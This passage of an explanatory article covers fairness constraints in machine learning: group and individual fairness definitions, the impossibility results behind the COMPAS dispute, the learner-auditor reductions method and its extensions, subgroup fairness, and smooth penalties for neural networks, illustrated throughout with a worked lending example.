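# Fairness constraints in a model's training, inference and exploration

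## Fairness constraints and the points where they act

A fairness constraint is a rule, built into a learning system, that limits how differently the system may treat groups or individuals. Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use statistical models to classify people, and a model can be accurate over a whole population while making most of its mistakes about one part of it. Psychometricians proposed formal tests for this kind of bias in educational and job exams in the 1960s and 1970s, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan recount in the textbook chapter *Classification*. Computer scientists took up the problem in the 2010s, when models were already screening loan applicants and informing bail decisions.

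Most fairness constraints compare groups that differ in a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race or sex. Take a lender with 1,000 applicants. Group A has 600 of them, of whom 360 would repay a loan. Group B has 400, of whom 160 would repay. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts, is therefore 60% in group A and 40% in group B. (Each group happens to contain 240 people who would default, which keeps the arithmetic easy.)

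### How accuracy alone produces unequal treatment

Training for accuracy looks for the model that makes the fewest mistakes on past cases. Every mistake counts the same, so a larger group has more influence on which model is chosen. Suppose the lender could adopt a scoring rule that cuts the error rate in group A by 5 percentage points and raises it in group B by 6. A procedure that minimises total error will adopt the rule, because it removes 30 mistakes and adds 24. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) illustrates the effect with college admissions. Suppose students in the majority hire tutors and retake the SAT until they get a good score, while students in the minority sit it once. The same score then predicts different college results in the two populations, and a single model that cannot fit both will fit the majority.

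Labels can also be biased. A model meant to predict crime learns from arrests, because nobody has data on who commits crimes, and police arrest more people where they patrol more. In lending, the data depend on earlier decisions, because the lender finds out who repays only among the people it accepted. Researchers call such data selective labels. A lender that wrongly refuses a group early on will not collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

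A gap can appear without any of these flaws. A lender with perfect foresight would still approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B because the base rates differ. Whether that is unfair depends on the definition of fairness, and arguably on why the base rates differ, which can't be determined from the outcomes alone.

Deleting the protected attribute from the data, the obvious remedy for unfairness, mostly doesn't work. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) attributes this to "redundant encodings", meaning that other features, taken together, predict the attribute anyway. For example, a whole browsing history can reveal a person's sex even though each visited website is only weak evidence of it. Deletion can also create errors. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large US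 online lender whose model excluded race and gender, as lenders do to comply with fair lending law. The model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated it for Black borrowers, so men and Black borrowers got relatively favourable prices. Adding race and gender to the model would have corrected both errors. Most people would not guess the direction of this bias, which is a reason to measure gaps between groups before imposing a constraint.

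### Three settings in which a system learns

In supervised learning, the system receives a fixed set of past examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ describes a person and $y_i$ records the outcome, and looks for a function that predicts $y$ from $x$ with the smallest average loss. In lending, the result is usually a score $r(x)$ that estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and the lender approves applicants who score above a threshold. If approving someone who defaults cost the same as rejecting someone who would repay, the best threshold would be 1/2. But a default costs the lender more than a repaid loan earns. *Classification* assumes, for illustration, that it costs six times as much, so a loan is profitable on average only when the probability of repayment exceeds 6/7, or about 86%. Supervised learning assumes that the decision does not influence the outcome.

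A bandit problem drops the fixed data set. The system chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value and sees only the result of the option it chose. It must therefore sometimes explore, which means choosing an uncertain option in order to learn its value, and give up what the best-looking option would have earned. Regret measures the loss. If $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the option chosen in round $t$, regret after $T$ rounds is

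$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}\right).$$

If a lender tries a loan product with a 50% repayment rate on 100 people when another product has a 60% rate, its regret is 10 repaid loans. Too little exploration can also reduce repayments, because the lender may settle permanently on the worse product. When the options are people or groups of people, exploration raises the question of whom to experiment on.

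Markov decision processes add consequences. In a bandit problem today's choice leaves tomorrow's options as they were; in a Markov decision process each action changes the state from which later decisions start, a contrast that *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws in surveying the field. The formal object has a set of states, a set of actions, a function $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ that gives the probability of the next state, a reward function $R$, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ picks an action in each state. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy that maximises expected discounted reward, which *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes as

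$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\right].$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. For the lender, the state might be the distribution of credit histories in each group. An applicant who is refused builds no repayment record, and a borrower who defaults damages theirs, so this year's approvals change next year's base rates. The groups' credit histories may therefore diverge even if a constraint holds in every round.

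### Where a constraint can act

The standard classification has three stages. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for example by relabelling examples, transforming features so that they no longer reveal the protected attribute, or reweighting records. In the loan example, if every record from group B counts 1.5 times, both groups carry a weight of 600. The scoring rule that removed 30 mistakes in group A now adds the equivalent of 36 in group B, so the learner no longer adopts it. Pre-processing does not guarantee that the resulting model meets any particular limit, however, because it changes the training data without directly constraining the model's output.

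In-processing puts the constraint on the learning algorithm itself. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, gives the two usual forms. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss of model $h$ on the training data and $\Delta(h)$ its fairness gap. The designer can solve

$$\min_h \mathcal{L}(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta(h)\le\varepsilon,$$

or minimise $\mathcal{L}(h)+\lambda\,\Omega(h)$, where $\Omega$ measures unfairness and $\lambda\ge 0$ sets its price. The constrained form names the gap that the designer will tolerate. With the penalty, the designer names a price and finds out afterwards how large a gap remains. A Lagrange multiplier connects the two: it is a price on violating the constraint that the algorithm raises for as long as the violation lasts.

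Post-processing adjusts a trained model's outputs without changing the model. The most common method is threshold adjustment, which sets a separate score cut-off for each group. Post-processing works even when the model's internals are inaccessible, but the lender has to know each applicant's group when making the decision.

Published research leans heavily towards training. A 2024 review by Hort and colleagues of 341 publications counted 212 in-processing methods, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, according to Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*. (The numbers add up to more than 341, presumably because some publications combine stages.)

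Constraints can also act at two points that fit the three-stage scheme badly. The first is inference, when a trained model produces its outputs. An operator can restrict each next item in a ranking, or each next word in a text, without changing the model's weights. This technically counts as post-processing because it alters outputs after training, but the lender sets a threshold once from statistics on many people, whereas a restriction at inference has to work on one output while it is being produced. The second point is exploration, where a constraint limits which people the system may use in order to learn. Such a constraint shapes future data, so it falls outside the three-stage scheme, which starts from a complete data set.

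### What the constraint can demand

Write $G$ for an applicant's group, $Y=1$ if the applicant would repay, and $\hat Y=1$ if the lender approves the loan. Demographic parity requires the lender to accept every group at the same rate:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=B).$$

Exact equality is hard to reach on finite data, so designers allow slack, the amount of violation that the constraint still permits. With slack $\varepsilon=0.05$, the two acceptance rates may differ by 5 percentage points. The size of a violation depends on how the constraint compares the rates. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) compares each group's rate with the overall acceptance rate. The perfect-foresight lender, who accepts 52% of all applicants, then shows deviations of 8 and 12 points, whereas comparing the two groups directly gives 20. The four-fifths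 rule in US employment guidelines uses a ratio instead: each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The perfect-foresight lender would also fail this rule, with a ratio of 40/60, or 67%.

A small slack also requires large samples. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises audits that compare a single measured gap with a fixed limit without accounting for chance. If a lender's true acceptance rates for two groups were identical and near 50%, a sample of 600 applicants from one group and 400 from the other would still show a gap of more than 5 points about one time in eight.

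Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity on two grounds. A lender can satisfy it by picking carefully in group A and at random in group B, as long as the percentages match. And it rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ, since the lender could close the 20-point gap only by refusing people who would repay or approving people who would default. Their alternative, equalized odds, compares like with like:

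$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,G=B)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

For $y=1$, the formula equalises the true positive rate, the share of people who would repay that the lender approves. For $y=0$, it equalises the false positive rate, the share of people who would default that the lender approves. Slack applies to each rate as before. Equal opportunity keeps only the condition for $y=1$, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. The perfect predictor satisfies both equal opportunity and the full pair of conditions, since its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in each group. It still violates demographic parity, because it approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other.

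Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds uses the label as the measure of what people deserve. This is a weakness when the recorded outcome is a product of discrimination, as arrests may be, because equalizing error rates against that record does little to correct the discrimination.

Calibration concerns the score and not the decision. A score $R$ satisfies calibration by group if

$$P(Y=1\mid R=r,G=g)=r\quad\text{for every score } r \text{ and group } g,$$

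so that of the applicants with a score of 0.7, 70% repay in group A and 70% in group B. A slack version lets the two sides differ by $\varepsilon$. The related criterion for yes-or-no decisions is predictive parity, which requires equal precision: the same share of approved applicants repays in every group. Ordinary training often delivers calibration with no constraint at all, provided the model can work out group membership from the features. *Classification* shows this for a standard model that predicts income from US census data, whose scores came out nearly calibrated across racial groups and between the sexes. Coots and colleagues' lender is the counterexample, and the fact that adding race and gender would fix it suggests that its remaining features did not identify the groups well enough.

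All of these are promises to groups, and they bind only on average. Individual fairness is a promise about pairs of people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, assume a metric $d(x,y)$ that measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and require of a randomised decision rule $M$ that

$$D\big(M(x),M(y)\big)\le d(x,y),$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two people's probabilities of each outcome. If two loan applicants lie 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 points. The metric itself does the work of slack here. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would set it, in public. Chouldechova and Roth reply that agreeing on such a metric means solving a hard fairness problem before the algorithm starts, and they count this as the main obstacle to using the definition. They also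 describe a different individual definition, which forbids favouring a less qualified person over a more qualified one.

A variant that needs less agreement compares a person with a copy of the same person who differs only in the protected attribute. Auditors of language models use a similar test. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave four models real US mortgage applications in matched versions that placed the home in either a mostly White or a minority neighbourhood. Three of the four models denied the minority versions significantly more often. The widest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B on Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York (54.7% denied against 34.0%), whereas Mistral-7B showed almost no gap. These are small open models, far behind the best systems of late 2026, so the results show that the problem can occur but are weak evidence of how common it now is.

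### Why the definitions collide

A designer might hope to impose several definitions at once. When base rates differ, arithmetic forbids most combinations. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, PPV the precision of the approvals (the "positive predictive value"), and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, so that $1-\text{FNR}$ is the true positive rate. In a group of $n$ people there are $np(1-\text{FNR})$ correct approvals and $n(1-p)\text{FPR}$ mistaken ones. The ratio of mistaken to correct approvals is also $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the identity in Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

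$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

The factor $p/(1-p)$ is 1.5 in group A and 0.67 in group B. If precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, the false positive rates must therefore differ, unless both are zero. Suppose an imperfect lender approves 80% of the people in each group who would repay, and 80% of the people it approves in each group do repay. It then approves 72 of the 240 would-be defaulters in group A (30%) and 32 of the 240 in group B (13%). If it raises group B's rate to 30% to match and still approves 80% of those who would repay, precision in group B falls to 64%, so approved applicants are less likely to repay there than in group A.

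| Group A / group B | Perfect predictor | Imperfect, equal precision | Imperfect, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 360 / 160 | 360 / 160 | 360 / 200 |
| Acceptance rate | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% | 60% / 50% |
| True positive rate | 100% / 100% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
| False positive rate | 0% / 0% | 30% / 13% | 30% / 30% |
| Precision | 100% / 100% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 64% |

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for scores. They ask for calibration by group, plus the same average score in both groups among people who would repay (call it $u$) and among people who would not ($v$). Calibration forces a group's average score to equal its base rate, so the loan example has to satisfy

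$$0.6u+0.4v=0.6\quad\text{and}\quad 0.4u+0.6v=0.4.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $u-v=1$. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so $u=1$ and $v=0$, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and other solutions would exist. All the conditions can therefore hold only with equal base rates or perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues show that meeting all of them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

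Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. In the loan example, equalized odds makes the acceptance gap 0.2 times the difference between the true and false positive rates, so exact parity would require the lender to approve good and bad risks equally often. Allowing a 5-point acceptance gap helps a little, but both definitions can then hold only if the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by no more than 25 points, which describes a rather uninformative model.

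The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, was a conflict of this kind. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica showed that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high-risk label. The company, Northpointe, answered that its scores satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were correct. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates, and in the Florida data Chouldechova examined, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

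Someone therefore has to choose which definitions of fairness to enforce. Agarwal and colleagues' training method accepts several at once, but they note that its guarantees become vacuous if the definitions contradict each other. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. A sensible choice depends on whether the label is trusted and which kind of mistake does the harm. A mistaken refusal denies a creditworthy borrower a loan, while a mistaken high-risk score may deprive a defendant of their freedom. The person who writes the constraint must also pick the groups and the slack. An optimiser needs all of these as inputs and will enforce a badly chosen constraint as strictly as a good one.

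## Constrained training as a game between a learner and an auditor

Once someone has chosen the definition, the groups and the slack, a training algorithm has to find the most accurate model that meets the resulting constraint. Ordinary training software can't do this directly because it takes individual labelled examples, usually with weights, while a limit on the gap between two acceptance rates applies to the whole data set. Agarwal and colleagues published a method in 2018 that turns such a limit into penalties on individual examples, trains an ordinary model with them, measures the remaining violation, then adjusts the penalties and repeats. They call it a reduction because it turns one constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones. It works with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples.

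### From constraints to prices

The method needs every constraint as a linear inequality on conditional averages. Let $h(X)=1$ if model $h$ approves an applicant with features $X$. The acceptance rate in group A is then the conditional average $\mu_A(h)=\mathbb{E}[h(X)\mid G=A]$, and $\mu_*(h)=\mathbb{E}[h(X)]$ is the rate among all applicants. Demographic parity with slack $\varepsilon$ takes two inequalities for group A,

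$$\mu_A(h)-\mu_*(h)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad \mu_*(h)-\mu_A(h)\le\varepsilon,$$

and the same pair for group B. Collecting the averages in a vector $\mu(h)$ and their signs in a matrix $M$ gives the compact form $M\mu(h)\le c$, where every entry of $c$ is $\varepsilon$. Equalized odds fits the same form. Its averages run over people who share both a group and an outcome, so two groups need eight inequalities instead of four.

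Next, each inequality $k$ gets a price $\lambda_k\ge 0$, its Lagrange multiplier. Adding the priced violations to the error rate gives the Lagrangian

$$L(Q,\lambda)=\text{err}(Q)+\sum_k\lambda_k\big(\gamma_k(Q)-c_k\big),$$

where $\gamma_k(Q)$ is the $k$-th entry of $M\mu(Q)$. The letter $Q$ stands for a lottery over models, and a single model is the special case in which one model has probability 1.

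Agarwal and colleagues treat $L$ as the payoff in a game between two algorithms. The learner chooses the randomized classifier $Q$ to make $L$ small, and the auditor chooses the constraints' Lagrange multipliers to make it large, with their sum capped at $B$. (The 2018 paper calls the players the "Q-player" and the "λ-player"; the names used here come from the work on subgroups described below.) A positive multiplier on a constraint that holds with room to spare lowers $L$, so the auditor gains only by raising the multipliers on violated constraints. If the learner leaves a violation, the auditor can raise its multiplier to $B$. When $B$ is large enough, the learner's best strategy is therefore the most accurate randomized classifier that comes close to satisfying every constraint.

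### The update rule and the stopping test

The auditor keeps a running score $\theta_k$ for each constraint. All scores start at zero, and in every round the auditor converts them into prices:

$$\lambda_k=B\,\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{1+\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

The learner trains the model $h_t$ that minimises $L$ at those prices. The auditor then measures the model's violations and updates each score with a learning rate $\eta$:

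$$\theta_k\leftarrow\theta_k+\eta\,\big(\gamma_k(h_t)-c_k\big).$$

This rule is called exponentiated gradient because each constraint's weight depends exponentially on its accumulated violation. The most violated constraint's score rises fastest, but the score of every violated constraint rises relative to the scores of those that hold. In the first round all weights are equal, so the weight on the constraint against accepting too many people from group A cancels the weight on the constraint against accepting too few, and the learner trains the unconstrained model.

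Prices can overshoot, and the model may swing from favouring one group to favouring the other. The algorithm therefore keeps averages. After $t$ rounds, $\hat Q_t$ is the lottery that gives each of the $t$ trained models an equal chance, and $\hat\lambda_t$ is the average of the prices. The stopping test measures how much either player could still gain by switching to its best reply:

$$\nu_t=\max\Big\{L(\hat Q_t,\hat\lambda_t)-\min_h L(h,\hat\lambda_t),\ \ \max_\lambda L(\hat Q_t,\lambda)-L(\hat Q_t,\hat\lambda_t)\Big\}.$$

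Training ends when $\nu_t$ falls below a tolerance $\nu$ the designer set in advance. The auditor's best reply is easy to find. If the lottery satisfies all the constraints, the reply puts no weight on any of them, and otherwise it puts the whole budget $B$ on the most violated one. Finding the learner's best reply takes one more training run.

### One round with the lender

At fixed prices $L$ is an average over applicants, so the learner can minimise it by attaching to each applicant $i$ a cost of refusal $C_i^0$ and a cost of approval $C_i^1$. For demographic parity, Agarwal and colleagues derive

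$$C_i^0=\mathbf{1}\{Y_i=1\},\qquad C_i^1=\mathbf{1}\{Y_i=0\}+\frac{\lambda_g}{p_g}-(\lambda_A+\lambda_B).$$

Here $g$ is the applicant's group, $p_g$ is that group's share of all applicants, and $\lambda_g$ is the penalty weight on excess acceptance in the group minus the penalty weight on a shortfall. The first term in each formula counts an ordinary mistake. Dividing by $p_g$ accounts for one approval changing a small group's acceptance rate more than a large group's, and the final term accounts for its effect on the overall rate.

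Suppose the unconstrained model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which puts group A 8 points above the overall rate of 52%. The auditor responds with a net penalty weight of 0.1 on group A's excess and none on group B. In a real run it would also penalize group B's 12-point shortfall, which would shift the penalties in the same direction. Group A makes up 60% of the applicants, so the penalty for approving one of its members rises by $0.1/0.6-0.1=0.067$. The penalty for approving someone from group B falls by 0.1.

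For an applicant who would repay with probability $r$ and whose group has adjustment $\delta$, the expected loss is $1-r+\delta$ for approval and $r$ for refusal. Approval therefore has the lower expected loss when $r>(1+\delta)/2$. A model that takes group as an input will move its cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.533 in group A and to 0.45 in group B, much as threshold adjustment would after training.

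If 30 people in group A score between 0.5 and 0.533, and 40 in group B score between 0.45 and 0.5, the lender now approves 330 of 600 and 200 of 400, which shrinks the gap in approval rates from 20 percentage points to 5. If scores are spread evenly within those bands, the lender makes only about three more mistakes per 1,000 applicants, because the people whose decisions changed had nearly even odds of repaying. The groups' approval rates still differ from the new overall rate of 53% by 2 and 3 points. If the allowed slack is smaller than that, the auditor raises the penalties again.

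The finished model doesn't need the applicant's group as an input. Without it, the model minimises the average adjustment given the features it does have. An applicant whose file fits the two groups equally well gets an adjustment of $-0.017$ and a cut-off of about 0.49. The lender must still know the protected attribute of everyone in the training data, which many lenders do not collect or may not use. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (Alabi, 2019) gives versions of the method that limit how much the trained model can reveal about any one person's attribute.

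### Why the answer is a lottery

Randomising between models helps when no single model gives the right trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Suppose one model makes 100 mistakes with a 20-point gap, another makes 140 mistakes with no gap, and the learner can find no useful model in between. A lottery that uses the second model three times out of four has a gap of 5 points and makes 130 mistakes on average. With a slack of 5 points, the lottery meets the constraint and makes 10 fewer mistakes on average than the second model alone. A game restricted to single models also may not have an equilibrium. Randomising guarantees one because error rates and acceptance rates are linear in the lottery's probabilities.

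Two applicants with identical files can get different answers, because the lender draws a model at random for each decision. The lottery still passes the individual fairness test of Dwork and colleagues, which compares probabilities, because both applicants had the same chance of approval. Equal chances are unlikely to satisfy the applicant who is refused, and anyone who can reapply gets another draw. The randomness affects only people on whom the models disagree, in practice mostly those near the cut-off. An even lottery between a model that favours group A by 10 points and one that favours group B by 10 has no gap on average, even though every decision comes from a model that violates the constraint.

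For users who want a single deterministic model, even if it is less accurate or modestly violates the constraint, Agarwal and colleagues propose grid search, which trains one model for each of a range of fixed penalty weights and lets the designer pick. With two groups and demographic parity, the search has one dimension because the adjustments must balance: $p_A\delta_A+p_B\delta_B=0$, as in $0.6\times0.067=0.4\times0.1$. Equalized odds with two groups needs two dimensions. With four groups, demographic parity needs three dimensions and equalized odds needs six, which at 20 values per dimension means 8,000 and 64 million training runs. Where grid search was feasible, its models did about as well on test data as the randomised ones, so there seems to be little reason to randomise with two groups.

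### What the guarantee covers

With a suitable learning rate, the algorithm stops within $4\rho^2B^2\ln(K+1)/\nu^2$ rounds, where $K$ is the number of inequalities and $\rho$ is the largest amount by which any model can violate one (at most 2). On the training data, the lottery it returns has an error rate at most $2\nu$ above that of the best lottery that satisfies the constraints, and it violates each inequality by at most $(1+2\nu)/B$.

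These bounds are very loose. To guarantee that the gaps exceed the slack by no more than about one percentage point, the lender needs $B=100$. With $\nu=0.01$, the bound for demographic parity between two groups is then 2.6 billion rounds. Nobody trains for that long, so the designer has to rely on measuring the finished model's gaps.

The guarantee also requires the learner to find the model with the lowest total of error and fairness penalties in every round. This is computationally hard for many model families, so in practice software finds an approximate solution. Retraining from scratch each round is impractical for large neural networks, so developers instead update the network's weights and the penalties together in small gradient steps. The training examples must also be a random sample of the people the model will later be used on. A lender that knows outcomes only for the applicants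 it accepted does not have such a sample.

Even with a random sample, the fairness guarantee is weakest for the smallest group. The uncertainty about a group's acceptance rate typically shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many people. Equalized odds requires estimates from even smaller samples. The lender has 400 applicants from group B, but estimates the true positive rate from only the 160 who would repay.

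Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on data about US incomes, COMPAS defendants, US law students and Dutch occupations, using logistic regression and boosted decision trees as learners. On held-out data, the method removed most of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except in the Dutch data, where errors rose the most.

Some fairness definitions, including predictive parity and calibration, don't fit this method, which requires the condition in each average to be fixed before training, as it is in "applicants from group B who would repay". Predictive parity conditions on approval and calibration conditions on the score, and both change with the model. The constraint is then no longer linear, so its value for a lottery between two models can differ from the average of their values. Suppose one model approves 50 people in group B, of whom 45 repay (90%), and another approves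 200, of whom 120 repay (60%). An even lottery between them approves 125 people on average, of whom 82.5 repay, so its precision is 66%, while the average of the two models' precisions is 75%.

### Fairness gerrymandering

A constraint on race and another on sex can both hold while a model treats people very badly where the two attributes cross. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a population split evenly by race and sex, and a model that approves only Black men and white women:

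| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every rate that the two constraints compare is 50%, so an auditor that can only check race and sex separately finds no violation to penalize, even though no Black woman can get a loan.

For two attributes the remedy is to add a constraint for each combination. But the number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no attribute, and 20 attributes already produce more than a million. Nor can a designer demand equality for every conceivable subgroup, since any imperfect model is unfair to the group consisting of the people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues instead let the designer choose a structured family of subgroups, such as all combinations of attributes, or all groups that a weighted sum of the attributes can pick out. For false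 positives, every subgroup $g$ in the family must satisfy

$$P(g,\,Y=0)\cdot\big|\text{FPR}(g)-\text{FPR}\big|\le\gamma.$$

The first factor is the share of all applicants who belong to $g$ and would default. It stops chance fluctuations in tiny subgroups from dominating, but it also leaves those subgroups with little protection. At $\gamma=0.005$, a subgroup may deviate by 5 points if its would-be defaulters make up 10% of all applicants, and by 50 points if they make up 1%.

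The game is the same as before, except that the auditor can no longer keep a separate weight for every constraint. In each round it searches for the subgroup with the largest violation and puts all the weight it is allowed on that subgroup's constraint. The learner responds to the average of the auditor's past choices. Suppose that average puts a weight of 0.5 on an excess of false positives in a subgroup containing 20% of the would-be defaulters. Mistakenly approving a would-be defaulter then adds 1.4 to the learner's loss inside the subgroup and 0.9 outside it, instead of 1.

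Finding the worst-treated subgroup is itself a learning problem. The auditor tries to predict the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone, and any rule that succeeds identifies a group that the model treats unusually. In the example above, "Black man or white woman" predicts every approval. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is computationally equivalent to a standard learning problem that is intractable in the worst case, even for simple combinations of attributes. Practical auditors therefore use quick approximations, such as linear regression. Any violation they find is real, but they can miss subgroups that the model treats worse.

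In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested whether gerrymandering arises unintentionally. They trained linear models on four data sets and compared subgroup constraints with constraints on single attributes. The single-attribute constraints left clearly more subgroup unfairness on three of the data sets, but did nearly as well as the subgroup constraints on the law school data.

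Accuracy fell most on the data set used to predict whether a US community has a high rate of violent crime. The worst subgroup violation fell from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rate rose by a third, from 12% to 16%. The authors nevertheless regard the losses of accuracy across their data sets as mild.

In a smaller version with two protected attributes, the shares of white and Black residents, Kearns and colleagues could check all 400 subgroups on a grid. At first, the model wrongly labelled mostly white communities as violent more often. By round 7 it had overcorrected and made this mistake more often about mostly Black communities, and by round 13 the imbalance had reversed again. After 1,301 rounds no subgroup on the grid had a violation above 0.0028, so the approximate auditor hadn't missed any large violations on the grid.

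On US income data, the game had not converged after about 180,000 rounds, though it had produced a useful range of models by then. All the measurements come from the training data, so they don't show how well subgroup fairness carries over to new people. This limitation matters more for subgroup fairness than for fairness between two large groups, because a flexible auditor can find patterns that exist only in the sample.

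Exponentiated gradient, grid search and the subgroup method have since been added to the open-source toolkits Fairlearn and AIF360. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) reviewed the documentation of such toolkits in *BiMi Sheets* and found many gaps. They found no description of the subgroup method's general approach and no clear statement of which kinds of protected attributes it can handle, even though the reason to use it is that it handles many attributes together.

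### More than two outcomes, more than one constraint

The original method handles yes-or-no decisions, and its experiments imposed one fairness definition at a time. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends it to more than two outcomes and to several definitions at once. Its version of demographic parity requires every group to receive each outcome at the same rate, so nobody has to choose a favourable outcome. In every round, each training example gets one weight per outcome, which combines the loss from a mistake with the auditor's current penalties for violating the constraints. The algorithm relabels the example with the highest-weighted outcome and trains an ordinary weighted classifier on the relabelled data. The auditor's update is the same as before but covers more constraints.

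They tested the method with logistic regression on seven data sets with more than two outcomes. On five of these, accuracy fell by half a point at most under any of the constraints, and sometimes it rose. In the Parkinson's disease data, for example, demographic parity cut the gap between age groups from 21 points to 5 while accuracy went from 47.3% to 48.0%. (One of the five contains wines, with wine type standing in for the protected attribute, so it tests the optimiser but has no bearing on people.)

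The exceptions were the two data sets with the most outcomes, on obesity and crime. In the crime data, demographic parity reduced accuracy from 47% to 34% and still left a gap of 19 points. Training with a single constraint took about 10 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for the plain model, so it needed far fewer than the billions of rounds in the worst-case bound.

For yes-or-no decisions, the new element is a constraint that imposes both demographic parity and equalized odds. The results for US income data, with sex as the protected attribute, show why this might be useful. Among people with the same outcome, the model may be right more often about one sex than the other. The equal-opportunity gap in the table is the largest such difference across the possible outcomes.

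| Constraint | Accuracy | Acceptance gap (points) | Equal-opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 18.5 | 14.0 |
| Demographic parity | 81.7% | 1.8 | 26.9 |
| Equalized odds | 82.2% | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| Both | 82.9% | 7.7 | 11.9 |

Demographic parity alone nearly closed the acceptance gap but almost doubled the equal-opportunity gap. The combined constraint and equalized odds alone each reduced both gaps. Compared with the combination, equalized odds alone left a much smaller equal-opportunity gap and an acceptance gap less than 2 points larger. On the COMPAS data, equalized odds alone was better on both measures, with gaps of 4.7 and 3.2 points against 6.3 and 3.8 for the combination.

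Boubekraoui and colleagues recommend the combined constraint for binary decisions where fairness matters most, but these figures only weakly support that advice. Adding more penalties also can't remove the conflict between the two definitions when base rates differ.

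## Penalties, proxies and adversaries for training neural networks

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Training software works out how the loss would change if each of the network's weights moved slightly, then moves them all a small step in the direction that lowers it. An acceptance rate is useless for this purpose. If $f_\theta(x)$ is the score that a network with weights $\theta$ gives applicant $x$, and the lender approves positive scores, group B's acceptance rate is

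$$\frac{1}{400}\sum_{i\in B}\mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(x_i)>0\}.$$

A small change to the weights shifts every score slightly but usually moves none of them across zero, so the rate doesn't change and its gradient is zero. When an applicant's score does cross zero, the rate jumps by a quarter of a point. The learner in Agarwal and colleagues' game avoids this problem by training a new model each round, which is too slow for large networks.

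Sampling makes matters worse because each training step uses only a mini-batch, a small random sample of perhaps 100 examples. A mini-batch from the lender's data contains about 40 people from group B, of whom 16 would repay. A group that makes up 0.8% of the data is missing from 45% of such batches. A penalty on the size of the gap also introduces a bias. Even if the lender accepted half of each group, the two rates within a batch would differ by about 8 points on average, and training would keep correcting differences caused only by sampling. A Lagrange multiplier avoids this bias because it multiplies the signed gap, so errors in opposite directions cancel over many batches.

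### Smooth stand-ins and how they fail

The simplest way to get a gradient is to constrain something smoother than the acceptance rate. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, use the covariance between group membership $z_i$ (0 or 1) and the signed distance $d_\theta(x_i)$ from a person's features to the decision boundary:

$$-c\ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,d_\theta(x_i)\ \le\ c.$$

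For linear models this constraint is convex, so standard software can find the best solution. The trained model doesn't need the protected attribute. In tests on US income data and on a bank's marketing data, lowering $c$ brought the groups' acceptance rates closer together, often with a small loss of accuracy. The constraint worked less well for a race category that made up only 0.8% of the income data, because the covariance estimate was too noisy for the model to reach parity.

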